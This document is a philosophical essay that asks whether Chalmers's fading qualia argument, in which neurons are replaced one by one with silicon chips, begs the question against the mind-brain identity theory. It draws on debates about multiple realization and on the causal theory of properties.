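# Does the silicon neuron replacement argument beg the question against the mind-brain identity theory?

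## The replacement argument and the theory it is aimed at

The silicon neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that perform the same functions. The question is what happens to the person's experience. Chalmers (1995) gave the best-known version, the fading qualia argument, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers concluded that the resulting all-silicon system would very probably be conscious.

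That conclusion is unwelcome to defenders of the mind-brain identity theory, who identify conscious states with brain states. Some of them answer that the argument begs the question because it rests on a premise they have no reason to accept unless they have already given up their theory. Whether they are right depends first on what the two sides believe, and then on what exactly the chips do.

### Identity, function and the octopus

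Type identity theorists hold that each kind of conscious state is identical to a kind of physical brain state. Their stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a class of thin nerve fibres, though C-fibre firing is a placeholder for whatever neural kind neuroscientists eventually find. On their view, pain is the neural state itself, just as water is H2O, and not a further effect that the state produces.

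The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the difference between types and individual instances with the string "1 1 2", which contains three numerals but only two types of numeral. A physicalist can say that each individual pain is some physical event without claiming that your pain and mine have anything physical in common. Type identity theorists make the stronger claim that wherever there is pain, there is the same kind of physical state.

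Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, no matter what plays that role. Pain, for them, is the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured limb. The usual comparison is with mousetraps. A spring with a bar and a box with a trapdoor are both mousetraps because both catch mice.

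If functionalists are right, relevantly different physical kinds might produce the same mental kind, which philosophers call multiple realization. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967. His most durable example is the octopus, which seems capable of pain even though its nervous system differs greatly from a human one. The argument that philosophers took from him has two premises. The first is that distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds. The second is that if distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them. It follows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

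The argument is valid, so an identity theorist must either reject a premise or narrow the theory. David Lewis narrowed it in 1969, arguing that pain may be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. He compared this to a lottery that has only one winning number each week. We can say without contradiction that the winning number is 03 this week and was 61 last week. Other identity theorists doubt that the octopus is a counterexample, and ask whether its nervous system might share some neural kind with ours.

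Putnam also appealed to hypothetical creatures, including silicon androids. The identity theorist seems better able to resist this example than that of the octopus. An octopus arguably feels pain, because it is an animal with neurons and a history of avoiding injury. But someone who identifies pain with a neural state has little reason to grant that a silicon android would feel it. Anyone who wants to use the android against the theory therefore needs an argument that it would be conscious, and the replacement series seems to offer one.

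Chalmers aims the replacement argument at anyone who thinks that a system could match the brain's organization and still lack experience because it is made of the wrong material, rather than at identity theorists in particular. Such people have relied on odd examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to carry out the functions of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. John Searle used water pipes in the same way. Chalmers replies that it is equally counterintuitive that a mass of a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, "and yet it happens". Neither side's intuitions persuade the other. He offers the replacement argument as a way to break this stand-off, so it has to persuade people who are not already functionalists.

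### Sameness of organization

The argument depends on what the chips preserve, which Chalmers calls functional organization. This is the pattern of dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the nature of the parts. Specifying it requires a number of abstract components, a number of possible states for each component, and a system of dependency relations. These relations fix how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components' earlier states.

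In symbols, let s_i(t) be the state of component i at time t, let x(t) be the input and y(t) the output. With n components, the dependency relations are then a set of functions:

s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), x(t)), for each component i

y(t+1) = g(s_1(t), …, s_n(t))

A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into n parts, each with the right number of states, whose causal interactions match these functions. For example, a system might have two components with two states each, where each component moves at every tick into the state the other was in one tick earlier. Two electrical relays could do this, and so could two people holding flags, each copying the previous position of the other's flag. The relays and the people have the same functional organization, since the functions don't specify what the components are made of.

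A single object has many organizations, however, depending on the grain of the description, which is how finely it divides the object into parts and states. If one described a brain only as two hemispheres that affect each other, many things unlike brains would share its organization. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it would do in any circumstances, not just what it actually does. He thinks the level of individual neurons probably suffices for the brain, and that a coarser level might. The description needs to include the chemistry inside neurons only so far as that chemistry affects what the whole system is disposed to do.

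The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time in question, since a sleeping man and his waking twin may be organized alike but plainly do not have the same experiences. Two systems that meet all these conditions are functional isomorphs. According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original.

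### The argument in steps

The replacement scenario predates Chalmers, who describes it as relatively familiar. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, imagined integrated circuits replacing brain cells one by one. He remarked that, on Searle's view, the subject would keep talking as before but would eventually mean nothing by it. Steven Savitt published another replacement scenario in 1982, also in reply to Searle. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, used tiny homunculi instead of chips.

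Chalmers tells the story in the first person, but this section follows Mogensen (2025), *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, in calling the original subject Dave. Dave is at a basketball game, where the crowd is roaring and the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. He may also have a headache. Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave made entirely of silicon chips. The argument runs as follows.

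1. Assume that Robot has no experience at all, because silicon is the wrong material for it.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip where its predecessor had a neuron, and every system in the series is a functional isomorph of Dave.
3. Dave is conscious and Robot is not. So somewhere along the series experience either stops suddenly or fades out by degrees.
4. It is implausible that experience stops suddenly.
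5. If experience fades, then some system in the middle of the series, Joe, has only faint experiences. Joe is conscious, rational and unimpaired, and he is massively wrong about what he is experiencing.
6. It is implausible that a conscious, rational, unimpaired subject could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So the assumption in step 1 is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers begins his reductio by assuming his opponent's view so that he can derive something hard to believe from it. Silicon is only an example of a non-biological material.

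In the second step, each chip receives the signals the old neuron received and sends the signals the neuron would have sent, with transducers converting between chemistry and digital code. As the silicon region grows, its chips can exchange signals directly, and biochemical mechanisms remain only at its edge, until none that matter are left. If the brain's glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, turn out to help with processing, they count as components and chips replace them too. Because the organization stays the same at a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour, Dave, Joe and Robot all cheer at the same baskets and complain of the same headache.

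Chalmers gives several reasons for the fourth step. If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate an entire field of it, and switching back and forth between the neuron and its chip could turn experience on and off. Any particular point at which this happened would be arbitrary. One could also make the steps smaller than a neuron, so that replacing a few molecules would have to end experience. His main reason is that the laws of nature would have to contain a brute discontinuity unlike any that physicists know. He considers the reply that small causes sometimes have large effects, as in chaotic systems. He answers that the dependence in those systems is steep but still continuous, so there are intermediate values, and intermediate values of experience would amount to fading.

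The blinking is the weakest of these considerations. Mogensen points out that ordinary experience may already consist of discrete frames with gaps between them, a hypothesis he thinks is worth taking seriously on empirical grounds. We should not expect to notice such gaps, because we would have no experience during them. So experience that comes and goes is not absurd in itself. This point does not affect the appeal to continuity in the laws of nature, on which step 4 mainly depends.

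The remaining possibility is that Joe's experience fades. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink, and shades that Dave can tell apart look the same to Joe. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble to him, and the headache is a slight twinge. Yet he says everything that Dave says, exclaiming at the vivid uniforms and grumbling about the noise. On a functional account of judgment, he also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that a rational subject's judgments about its own experience are generally correct than that Joe could be so wrong about his own. The case against fading depends on that comparison. Step 6 is therefore the introspection premise, and much of the later dispute is about whether Chalmers is entitled to it.

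The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. Chalmers denies that he is reasoning this way. The puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases between heap and non-heap, whereas he allows that there might be a continuum between Dave and Robot and objects to what the middle of it would have to be like. He never uses the premise that one neuron can't make the difference between some experience and none.

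### What would follow, and how firmly

The seven steps concern natural possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers concedes that an unconscious Robot is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. But he argues that this settles nothing about the actual world, just as our ability to make sense of a world in which relativity is false is no evidence against relativity.

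Chalmers also offers the argument as a plausibility argument, not a proof. An opponent can insist that experience stops suddenly, or that Joe really is wrong about nearly everything he feels, and nobody can refute her. Chalmers claims only that these positions are harder to accept than she might have expected. He compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to deal with somehow, though it does not decide between them. The argument can therefore persuade only if its audience finds steps 4 and 6 independently plausible, so to assess the charge of begging the question, a reader has to ask where those judgments of plausibility come from.

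The conclusion is also conditional. The principle of organizational invariance is about functional isomorphs, and Mogensen notes that it would remain true if the laws of nature allowed no isomorph of a human brain except another one made of cells. The principle would then apply to no silicon systems. Chalmers accepts this, writing that if silicon cannot do what neurons do, then silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle.

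Step 7 also does not establish functionalism as defined above. If the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows that Robot has experiences, but it does not rule out that Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers argues against that possibility with the dancing qualia argument, in which a switch flips a subject between a neural circuit and its silicon double. According to Mogensen, Chalmers once thought this the stronger of the two arguments but has since changed his mind. Even with both arguments, he claims only that the right organization is enough for experience given the actual laws of nature. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism. It is compatible with property dualism, the view that experiences are properties over and above the physical ones, so it leaves open what experience is.

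This restraint does little to help the identity theorist. If pain is identical to a kind of neural state, then nothing can be in pain without being in that state, so a single naturally possible exception would refute the claim. But a conscious Robot is an exception only if its states and Dave's belong to different physical kinds, and that premise is not among the seven steps. The chips must therefore be similar enough to neurons to preserve Dave's organization, but different enough that their states belong to another physical kind.

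### Two faults with one name

Philosophers use "begging the question" for at least two faults. In the simpler one, a premise restates the conclusion in other words and so gives no reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that unbounded freedom of speech is good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone should have unlimited liberty to express their sentiments.

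The other fault depends on the audience. Suppose someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murder. The premise and conclusion are different propositions. But murder is by definition wrongful killing, and the dispute is about whether capital punishment is wrongful or justified. A defender of capital punishment could accept the premise only by already accepting the conclusion. An argument begs the question in this second way if it has a premise that its intended audience has no reason to accept unless they first grant the conclusion. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* makes a similar distinction between circular arguments, which fail as a way of coming to know something, and question-begging ones, which fail as a move in a debate.

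Neither fault makes an argument invalid: "It is raining, therefore it is raining" is valid. We should define the second fault narrowly, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise. If that were enough, every valid argument against a firm opponent would beg the question. An argument commits the second fault only if the opponent could have no reason, independent of the conclusion, to believe the disputed premise.

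Chalmers says his arguments cannot show that organization guarantees experience as a matter of logic. The most tenable way to get that result, he says, would be to assume analytic functionalism, the view that functionalism is true in virtue of what mental words mean, and assuming it here would be circular. He avoids that circularity, but this leaves open whether his arguments are circular in other ways.

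The definition of "functional isomorph" avoids the plainer fault of restating the conclusion, because it mentions components, states and dependencies but not experience. The description of a particular chip could still restate the conclusion, for instance if "does everything the neuron does" included producing experience. The fault that depends on the audience is harder to rule out. It is most likely to be found in the premise that Robot's states differ in kind from Dave's and in the claim in step 5 that Joe is unimpaired, which Block has called question-begging. The following sections test for both faults, beginning with how the dispute over the replacement part arose.

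## Corkscrews and silicon brains, and how the dilemma arose

The dilemma about the replacement chip arose from the dispute over multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro (2023) write in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that by the mid-1970s the identity theory had about as many supporters as the flat-Earth hypothesis. Most philosophers of mind thought multiple realization was obvious. In support, they had Putnam's octopus and three considerations that Ned Block and Jerry Fodor developed in 1972, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as the theory that all neurons have the same potential, the ability of neurons to change what they do over time, and the likelihood of artificial intelligence.

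In the mid-1990s Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger separately became dissatisfied with this debate. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they complain that both sides had relied on common-sense or ad hoc ideas of sameness and difference, and so had often talked past each other. To say whether pain has several realizations, we first need to know what makes two things different realizations of one kind rather than slightly different examples of the same realization. The answer also determines whether Robot's states differ in kind from Dave's.

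### Shapiro's corkscrews

Shapiro gave his answer in his 2000 paper "Multiple Realizations". Suppose two waiter's corkscrews have the same design, but one is steel and the other aluminium. The metals differ in weight, colour and chemistry, but these differences don't affect how the corkscrews pull corks. Shapiro concludes that they are not different realizations of a corkscrew, any more than two corkscrews of different colours would be. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew, however, work on different mechanical principles. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, which defends multiple realization against Shapiro's later work, presents this pair as his example of a difference that counts. In both cases, Shapiro counts two realizations as different only if they differ in causally relevant properties, meaning properties that affect how each thing contributes to the capacity in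 question.

Shapiro then turns the criterion into a dilemma for believers in multiple realization. If two things that seem to do the same job in different ways share their causally relevant properties, they are a single realization. If they do not, they belong to different kinds, and he doubts that anything of scientific interest unites them. Camera eyes and compound eyes both enable an animal to see, but that is already part of what we mean by an eye. Shapiro calls such generalizations "numbingly dull", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Jaegwon Kim had argued similarly in 1992 that scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, so a mental kind whose instances had different powers would not be a proper scientific kind.

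We can easily extend the criterion to a brain of silicon neurons, though this is an inference from Shapiro's corkscrew examples and not his own conclusion. If the chips contribute to thought and feeling in the same way that neurons do, then replacing neurons with silicon is like replacing a corkscrew's steel with aluminium, and Robot would realize the mind in the same way as Dave. If the chips contribute in some other way, Robot is more like the winged corkscrew. We can't tell which comparison is right just from knowing that the chips are silicon, because the mechanism matters rather than the material.

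Shapiro is generally sceptical, and in a passage that Rosenberg (2001) quotes in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, he asks why anyone who knows so little about how the brain produces a mind should be confident that there are many truly distinct ways to build one. Rosenberg answers that natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it can't discriminate between different structures with the same effects. Over long periods it should therefore produce causally different ways of performing almost any function. His example is heredity. Most genes are DNA, but retroviruses use RNA, and prions are proteins that transmit their shapes without any nucleic acid.

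An engineer who chose replacement chips only by the signals they sent would, like natural selection, be selecting for effects regardless of structure. We should then expect the chips to differ internally from neurons, much as Rosenberg expects evolved mechanisms with the same effects to differ in structure. This supports the claim that different mechanisms can have the same effects, but it doesn't show that they would produce the same experience, which is the point on which the identity theorist and Chalmers disagree.

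Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, attacks a different part of Shapiro's dilemma. He accepts that things with different causally relevant properties belong to different physical kinds, but denies that they therefore have nothing interesting in common. His main example is the Mach band, a stripe of exaggerated brightness or darkness that appears at the end of a brightness gradient. On the standard explanation, Mach bands are a side effect of lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor dampens its neighbours' signals and so sharpens edges. Horseshoe crabs achieve this with a nearly random tangle of fibres and the transmitter histamine, while mammals use orderly layers of specialized cells and the transmitter GABA. The two mechanisms are not interchangeable, yet Weiskopf reports that both animals perceive Mach bands. He allows that the standard explanation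 may be wrong, but even then crabs and mammals would perform lateral inhibition by different means.

He adds a case closer to Robot. Since the 1980s engineers have built silicon retinas, integrated circuits with lateral inhibition between adjacent units. Their electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas, although their structure is much simpler and their parts do different things. A silicon retina has no neurotransmitters, so a drug that blocks their release has no effect on it. Silicon and neural tissue can therefore perform at least one function of early vision by different mechanisms. This is good evidence about signals in a small part of the visual system, but it isn't evidence that anything made of silicon sees Mach bands.

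### Polger on how much the intuition supports

Polger (2002), in *Putnam's intuition*, distinguishes four interpretations of the intuition that makes people accept multiple realization. He argues that the standard way of stating multiple realizability is much stronger than this intuition alone. Some common formulations are almost certainly true and others are not at all plausible, but he argues that the plausible ones do not damage the identity theory.

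Whether the claim threatens the identity theory depends on how strong it is. The modest version says only that a creature whose brain differed slightly from ours could be in pain. An identity theorist can agree, because no two human brains are exactly alike either, and a neural kind can have varied members. The stronger version says that any suitably organized system could be in pain, whatever its material. That would refute the identity theory, but it is far from obvious, and granting the modest version gives us no reason to believe it. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is close to the stronger version. But he argues for it instead of treating it as something everyone already believes, so Polger's complaint about the intuition doesn't by itself answer the replacement argument.

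Polger developed his defence at length in *Natural Minds* (2004). According to Polger and Shapiro's summary in *Evidence and Modality*, the book distinguishes several theses about realization and functionalism, and argues that no single notion of realization makes functionalism superior to the identity theory. The argument covers possible realizations as well as actual ones, and relies very little on scientific evidence. Pilotti notes in a review of the book that Polger's identity theory centres on consciousness, which he treats as more fundamental to mental states than representation. Polger therefore can't dismiss the fading qualia argument as being about some other part of the mind, and his theory is in trouble if Robot is conscious and its states differ in kind from Dave's.

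### A test with four conditions

Polger and Shapiro combined their approaches in the 2016 book. They start from the job that multiple realization is supposed to do, which is to make trouble for brain-based theories of the mind. Only the kinds of sameness and difference that would make such trouble should count. From this they derive four conditions, which Polger and Shapiro state in terms of two ways of classifying things. Call them F and P, since in the cases that concern us F is a classification by function and P a classification by physical make-up. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

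- (i) As and Bs are of the same kind in F;
- (ii) As and Bs are of different kinds in P;
- (iii) the factors that lead P to separate As from Bs are among the factors that lead F to group them together;
- (iv) the variation between As and Bs in P is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind in F.

Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fail condition (iii), since colour has nothing to do with being a corkscrew. If their handles differ slightly in length, they pass (iii), because length affects leverage, but they fail (iv), because this is only the sort of difference we find between individual corkscrews. A digital watch and an analogue watch satisfy all the conditions, according to the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). They perform the same function by different mechanisms, and they differ from each other more than two analogue watches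 with minute hands of unequal length do.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa asked whether the conditions were meant to be necessary or only sufficient, since the authors often reject an example for failing just one of them. They replied that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for evidence of multiple realization, as they currently understand it. So a chip that fails any one of them is not evidence against the identity theory. Let A be a neuron in Dave's visual system and B the chip that replaces it.

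Condition (i) requires a classification that groups the neuron with the chip. Chalmers's definition of functional organization provides one, because both are the same numbered component and follow the same dependency function. But as Baysan stresses in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro treat multiple realization as a question about actual sciences, so a grouping invented for a thought experiment may not satisfy them. A better candidate is a working model in vision science. If the model describes units that inhibit their neighbours, and both the neuron and the chip behave as it predicts, they belong to the same kind by a standard scientists have independent reasons to use.

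Condition (ii) requires another classification that separates the neuron from the chip. Neurophysiologists describe cells by their structure, their connections and the transmitters they use. A hard-wired circuit with no transmitters is not any kind of neuron they recognize. The chip would fail this condition only if it duplicated the neuron so completely that a neurophysiologist had no grounds for telling them apart.

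Condition (iii) is harder to apply, and the answer depends on the chip's design. If a silicon chip gathers charge, leaks some of it and fires at a threshold, step for step as the neuron's membrane does, the change of material might be as irrelevant as the change from steel to aluminium, and the chip would fail the condition. If the chip instead converts incoming chemical signals into numbers, calculates what the neuron would have done and releases the corresponding chemicals, it works as differently from the neuron as a digital watch does from a clockwork one, and it meets the condition. Chalmers's description, in which transducers convert between chemistry and digital code, fits the second chip better.

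Condition (iv) excludes differences no greater than those among the neurons themselves. This excludes a lot, because neurons vary greatly. Weiskopf mentions that vertebrates have more than forty types of amacrine cell, which is just one class of retinal cell. Polger and Shapiro have also used the condition against a real biological case, the light-sensitive proteins in the cones of the eye. Aizawa quotes them as asking whether the differences among these proteins are distinct from individual differences among people with normal colour vision. A chip that differed from its neighbours only in firing slightly faster would also fail the condition. The calculating chip seems to pass, since no type of amacrine cell works by digital arithmetic.

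The calculating chip therefore has a good claim to be a second realization of the neuron's role in the circuit, but that doesn't make it a second realization of pain. Showing that pain has a second realization would require repeating the test with Dave's and Robot's whole brain states in place of the neuron and the chip. Condition (i) would then require that Dave and Robot both be in pain. Chalmers can't assume that they are, because he is trying to establish it. The identity theorist also can't cite Robot's failure to meet the condition as evidence if the only reason for saying that Robot fails is that it has no neurons.

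Both sides run a similar risk when they choose a grain, or level of detail, for describing minds and brains. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers find multiple realization everywhere because they describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Described this way, a human and an octopus share "pain" because their states loosely resemble each other, while small differences in their neurons count as differences in kind. Bechtel and Mundale recommend using the same grain for both minds and brains, and claim that identities across species then appear. But Weiskopf points out that one could always remove a difference in kind by describing the physical mechanism so coarsely that anything performing the function counts as physically the same, which he says begs the question against multiple realization. An identity theorist who classes the calculating chip with the neuron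 therefore needs a reason from neuroscience, beyond the fact that the chip does the neuron's job.

### Evidence for what is possible

Nobody has built Robot, so a defender of the replacement argument must rely on a claim about what is possible. Some philosophers fall back on such claims, arguing that even if mental states do not in fact have several realizations, they surely could. Polger and Shapiro reject this, remarking of the android from *Star Trek* that "stories about Commander Data are not data". They think we should choose the theory of mind that best accounts overall for mental phenomena in our world, and that evidence always bears on such a choice. In their view, if we lack evidence that multiple realization actually occurs, it should be harder to show that it is possible, not easier.

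Baysan agrees with Polger and Shapiro that the best evidence that something is possible is that it actually happens, but he calls this a truism and says they don't explain what else could support a claim of possibility. He also suspects them of treating the absence of known cases as support for the identity theory, though they say they do not accept that absence of evidence is in general evidence of absence. Finally, he objects that they consider only what the laws of nature allow, whereas an identity, if true, must hold in every possible world, including worlds with different laws. This last objection has little bearing on the fading qualia argument, because Chalmers also considers only what the actual laws allow.

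The demand for evidence applies most clearly to the replacement argument's claim that a series of functional isomorphs leads from Dave to Robot. Whether a chip could do everything in Dave's brain that affects his behavioural dispositions depends on facts about neurons and electronics, which imagining the operation doesn't establish. Silicon retinas are relevant evidence, although they reproduce only fragments of early vision. The demand has less force against the later steps, because Chalmers doesn't infer that a conscious Robot is possible from our ability to picture one. A critic who grants the series but denies that Robot is conscious still has to accept either that experience ends suddenly or that Joe is massively mistaken.

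Polger and Shapiro also defend a more modest theory than the one Chalmers's argument seems to threaten. Baysan notes that they define the identity theory as the claim that some mental kinds are neural kinds, and functionalism as the claim that all mental kinds have or could have several realizations. He regards both definitions as non-standard. If Robot were conscious and its states differed in kind from Dave's, being conscious would not be a neural kind. But unless the dancing qualia argument also succeeds, seeing red might still be identical to a kind of neural state, so the identity theory as they define it could still be true.

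### The dilemma in numbered premises

The identity theorist's reply to the replacement argument combines Kim's idea that causal powers determine kinds with Shapiro's dilemma. The version below is a reconstruction in standard form, not in Shapiro's or Polger's own words.

1. Either every chip in Robot has all the causal powers of the neuron it replaced, or some chip lacks at least one of them.
2. If a chip has all the causal powers of the neuron it replaced, it belongs to the same physical type as that neuron.
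3. If every chip belongs to the same physical type as the neuron it replaced, then Robot's states are of the same physical types as Dave's, and a conscious Robot is no exception to the identity theory.
4. If a chip lacks some causal power of the neuron it replaced, it does not preserve the neuron's function. **This is the step to be tested.**
5. If some chip does not preserve the function of the neuron it replaced, Robot is not a functional isomorph of Dave, and the fading qualia argument does not apply to it.
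6. So either a conscious Robot is no exception to the identity theory, or the fading qualia argument gives no reason to think that Robot is conscious.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is hard to dispute. The second premise depends on the view that powers determine physical types, and it is open to the objection that an identity theory which admits such chips has become functionalism.

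Premise 4 doesn't follow from anything in Shapiro's dilemma. He argues that two corkscrews that work by different mechanisms are different kinds with little of interest in common, not that one of them fails to pull corks. The winged corkscrew lacks some powers of the waiter's corkscrew but does the same job. Even two corkscrews of the same design can differ in their powers. A magnet will pick up an ordinary steel one but not an aluminium one, yet both pull corks. Likewise, a silicon retina can't respond to drugs that block transmitter release, but it still performs lateral inhibition.

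A defender of premise 4 might restrict it to powers relevant to the function. The premise then becomes nearly trivial, since a part that lacks a power it needs for its function can't perform that function. But premise 1 must be restricted in the same way for the argument to remain valid. The chip then either has all the relevant powers or lacks at least one. A chip that has them all may still differ from the neuron in many other powers, so premise 2 no longer guarantees that it belongs to the neuron's physical type. Shapiro would answer that only relevant powers count in deciding whether two realizations differ. That answer requires some independent way of determining which of a neuron's powers are relevant, and to what.

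The relation between parts and wholes is a further difficulty for the unrestricted premise. In 2003, Carl Gillett accused Shapiro of begging the question by assuming that a realized property and its realizers must belong to the same individual. Gillett holds that the realized property can belong to a whole and its realizers to the parts, and that the powers of the whole need not match those of the parts. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* illustrates this with a diamond, which can scratch glass, whereas each of its carbon atoms holds its neighbours in position. If brains are like this, a chip could lack some power of a neuron without the brain losing any power.

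Premise 4 would be more plausible if a neuron's function included more than passing on signals. Polger and Shapiro suspect that multiple realization seems obvious largely because philosophers think of cognition as computation, and describe computational states almost without mentioning what they are made of. They warn that a process can resemble computation without being computation. One can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer. A device that calculated a stomach's output would not digest anything by doing so.

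Unlike a stomach, a neuron produces much of its output as signals to other cells, and a chip that calculates and sends the right signals does that part of the neuron's work. The identity theorist has to show that the neuron does some other work too. Chalmers requires the chips to preserve only what fixes the system's behavioural dispositions. A chip that kept the powers relevant to behaviour but lacked some of the others would therefore satisfy his definition and be a counterexample to premise 4.

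## A chip with every causal power of the neuron

Suppose each chip in Robot can do and undergo everything the neuron it replaced could. According to the dilemma's second premise, the chip then belongs to the same physical type as the neuron, so the identity theorist can accept that Robot is conscious without revising the theory. Whether the premise is true depends on what makes two properties the same, a question philosophers have mostly debated without discussing brains.

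### Powers and properties

Shoemaker's *Causality and properties* (1980) starts from how we explain events. If a man gets a rash after taking a pill, we explain it by saying that the pill was penicillin and that he was allergic to penicillin, so we appeal to properties of the pill and the man. Shoemaker went on to defend the causal theory of properties, on which a property is the property it is because of what it contributes to the powers of the things that have it. In *Physical Realization*, he calls this whole contribution the property's causal profile, which includes both the effects the property helps to produce and whatever can cause a thing to have it. Rupert, in *The Causal Theory of Properties and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes a 1998 formulation on which properties with the same causal features are identical.

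Shoemaker's theory is about properties, whereas the premise is about chips and neurons, so the identity theorist needs another step. Suppose the neuron had a physical property that the chip lacked. On this theory, that property would affect what the neuron did or underwent in some circumstance. The chip would then behave differently in that circumstance, unless its other properties happened to compensate exactly. If we set aside such coincidences, a chip with all the neuron's causal powers also has all the neuron's physical properties, and so belongs to every physical type the neuron belongs to.

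Hawthorne's *Causal Structuralism* (2001) describes two views on which this reasoning fails. David Lewis held that a property has its powers only contingently, so negative charge could have had a different role. On the double aspect view, a property has its powers essentially but also has an inner nature, and two different inner natures could come with the same powers. On either view, a property has something beyond its causal profile, called its quiddity. There could then be two kinds of negative charge, charge 1 and charge 2, that affected every particle and every instrument in the same way. If the neuron's particles had charge 1 and the chip's had charge 2, the chip would have every power of the neuron and still differ from it physically.

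Shoemaker objects that we learn about properties only through their effects. If two properties could have the same causal profile, we could never know that two things shared a single property, or that a thing had kept a property over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quiddistically Different Worlds, Irremediable Ignorance, and Regress of Powers* reports that Lewis accepted this consequence and asked, "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" Hawthorne isn't persuaded by the objection either. He points out that similar reasoning would make us give up realism about physical objects, because we can't rule out being brains in vats. He adds that the causal theory also leaves us with this sort of ignorance. Two kinds of charge might differ only in how they would interact with a property that nothing actually has, and no experiment we could perform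 would reveal the difference.

Hawthorne thinks the better argument for Shoemaker's view is that we don't need quiddities. Everything scientists know about negative charge concerns its causal role, so it is unclear why we should suppose that there is anything more to it. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports

 a preference for the simpler theory rather than a refutation of its rivals.

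Richard Swinburne replies to Shoemaker with a regress argument in *Properties, causation, and projectibility* (1980). He argues that we attribute powers to things because of their effects, but every effect consists in something's having a property. If that property were also nothing but a potential to produce further effects, we would never reach anything that justified attributing a power. Alexander Bird has answered a related version of the regress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by arguing that the pattern of relations among powers could be enough to identify each one, much as each point in an irregular network can be identified by its connections alone. E. J. Lowe disputes Bird's answer.

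The identity theorist doesn't need to settle all of this, because a weaker thesis is enough. In *Physical Realization*, Shoemaker relies only on the claim that no two properties share a causal profile in the actual world. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (2011), he describes it as the claim that properties with the same profile are identical within any given world. This thesis allows that charge might have had a different role under different laws, but that possibility doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which concerns only what the actual laws allow.

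Someone who believes in quiddities could reject even the weaker thesis, but it is hard to see how this would help a critic of the identity theory. *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism* quotes a distinction between narrowly physical properties, which exclude quiddities, and broadly physical ones, which include them. Neuroscientists classify cells by narrowly physical properties, since no instrument can detect quiddities. If pain is a kind that neuroscientists could discover, cells with charge 1 and cells with charge 2 could both belong to it. A critic who insisted on broadly physical types would have to show that the chip and the neuron have different quiddities, and there could be no evidence of that.

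Russellian monists hold that the quiddities behind physical roles ground consciousness, so they could deny that a chip with the neuron's causal powers but the wrong quiddities contributes anything to experience. But they would then have to say whether Dave's experience stops suddenly or fades as the quiddities change, so the fading qualia argument applies to them too.

### The complete duplicate

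To have literally every causal power of a neuron, a chip must have the same mass, or a sensitive enough balance would register the difference. It must also give off the same heat, consume oxygen and glucose at the same rate, take up the same dyes and respond to the same anaesthetics. Silicon retinas already fail this condition because they don't respond to drugs as neurons do. Any part with silicon where the neuron has carbon compounds will fail too, since a chemist could tell samples of the two apart, and the capacity to produce a particular result in a chemical test is itself a causal power.

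So no silicon chip has every causal power of a neuron. Only another neuron does, or something no biologist could tell apart from one, whether it was grown in a dish or assembled atom by atom. If the new cells also have the same connections as the old ones, Robot is Dave with new neurons.

Even before hearing about fading qualia, an identity theorist would expect this Robot to be conscious, because its states belong to the same neural kinds as Dave's. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Polger argues that the main objections to the identity theory all describe some variation that would break the necessary one-to-one relation identity requires between kinds of sensation and kinds of brain process. He says possible variation is a problem only if the physical states differ too much for any neurological law to unify them but are still similar enough to count as the same kind of sensation.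 A duplicate neuron obeys every law the original did, so it provides no such variation.

If the chips have every causal power of the neurons they replace, the fading qualia argument doesn't beg the question against the identity theorist, who has independent reasons to accept its conclusion. The argument also doesn't damage her theory.

The argument would still be circular if the chip's stipulated powers included a power to produce experience. The identity theorist recognizes no such power in addition to the physical ones, but a property dualist may. We therefore have to understand the neuron's powers as physical powers, which we can specify without mentioning experience.

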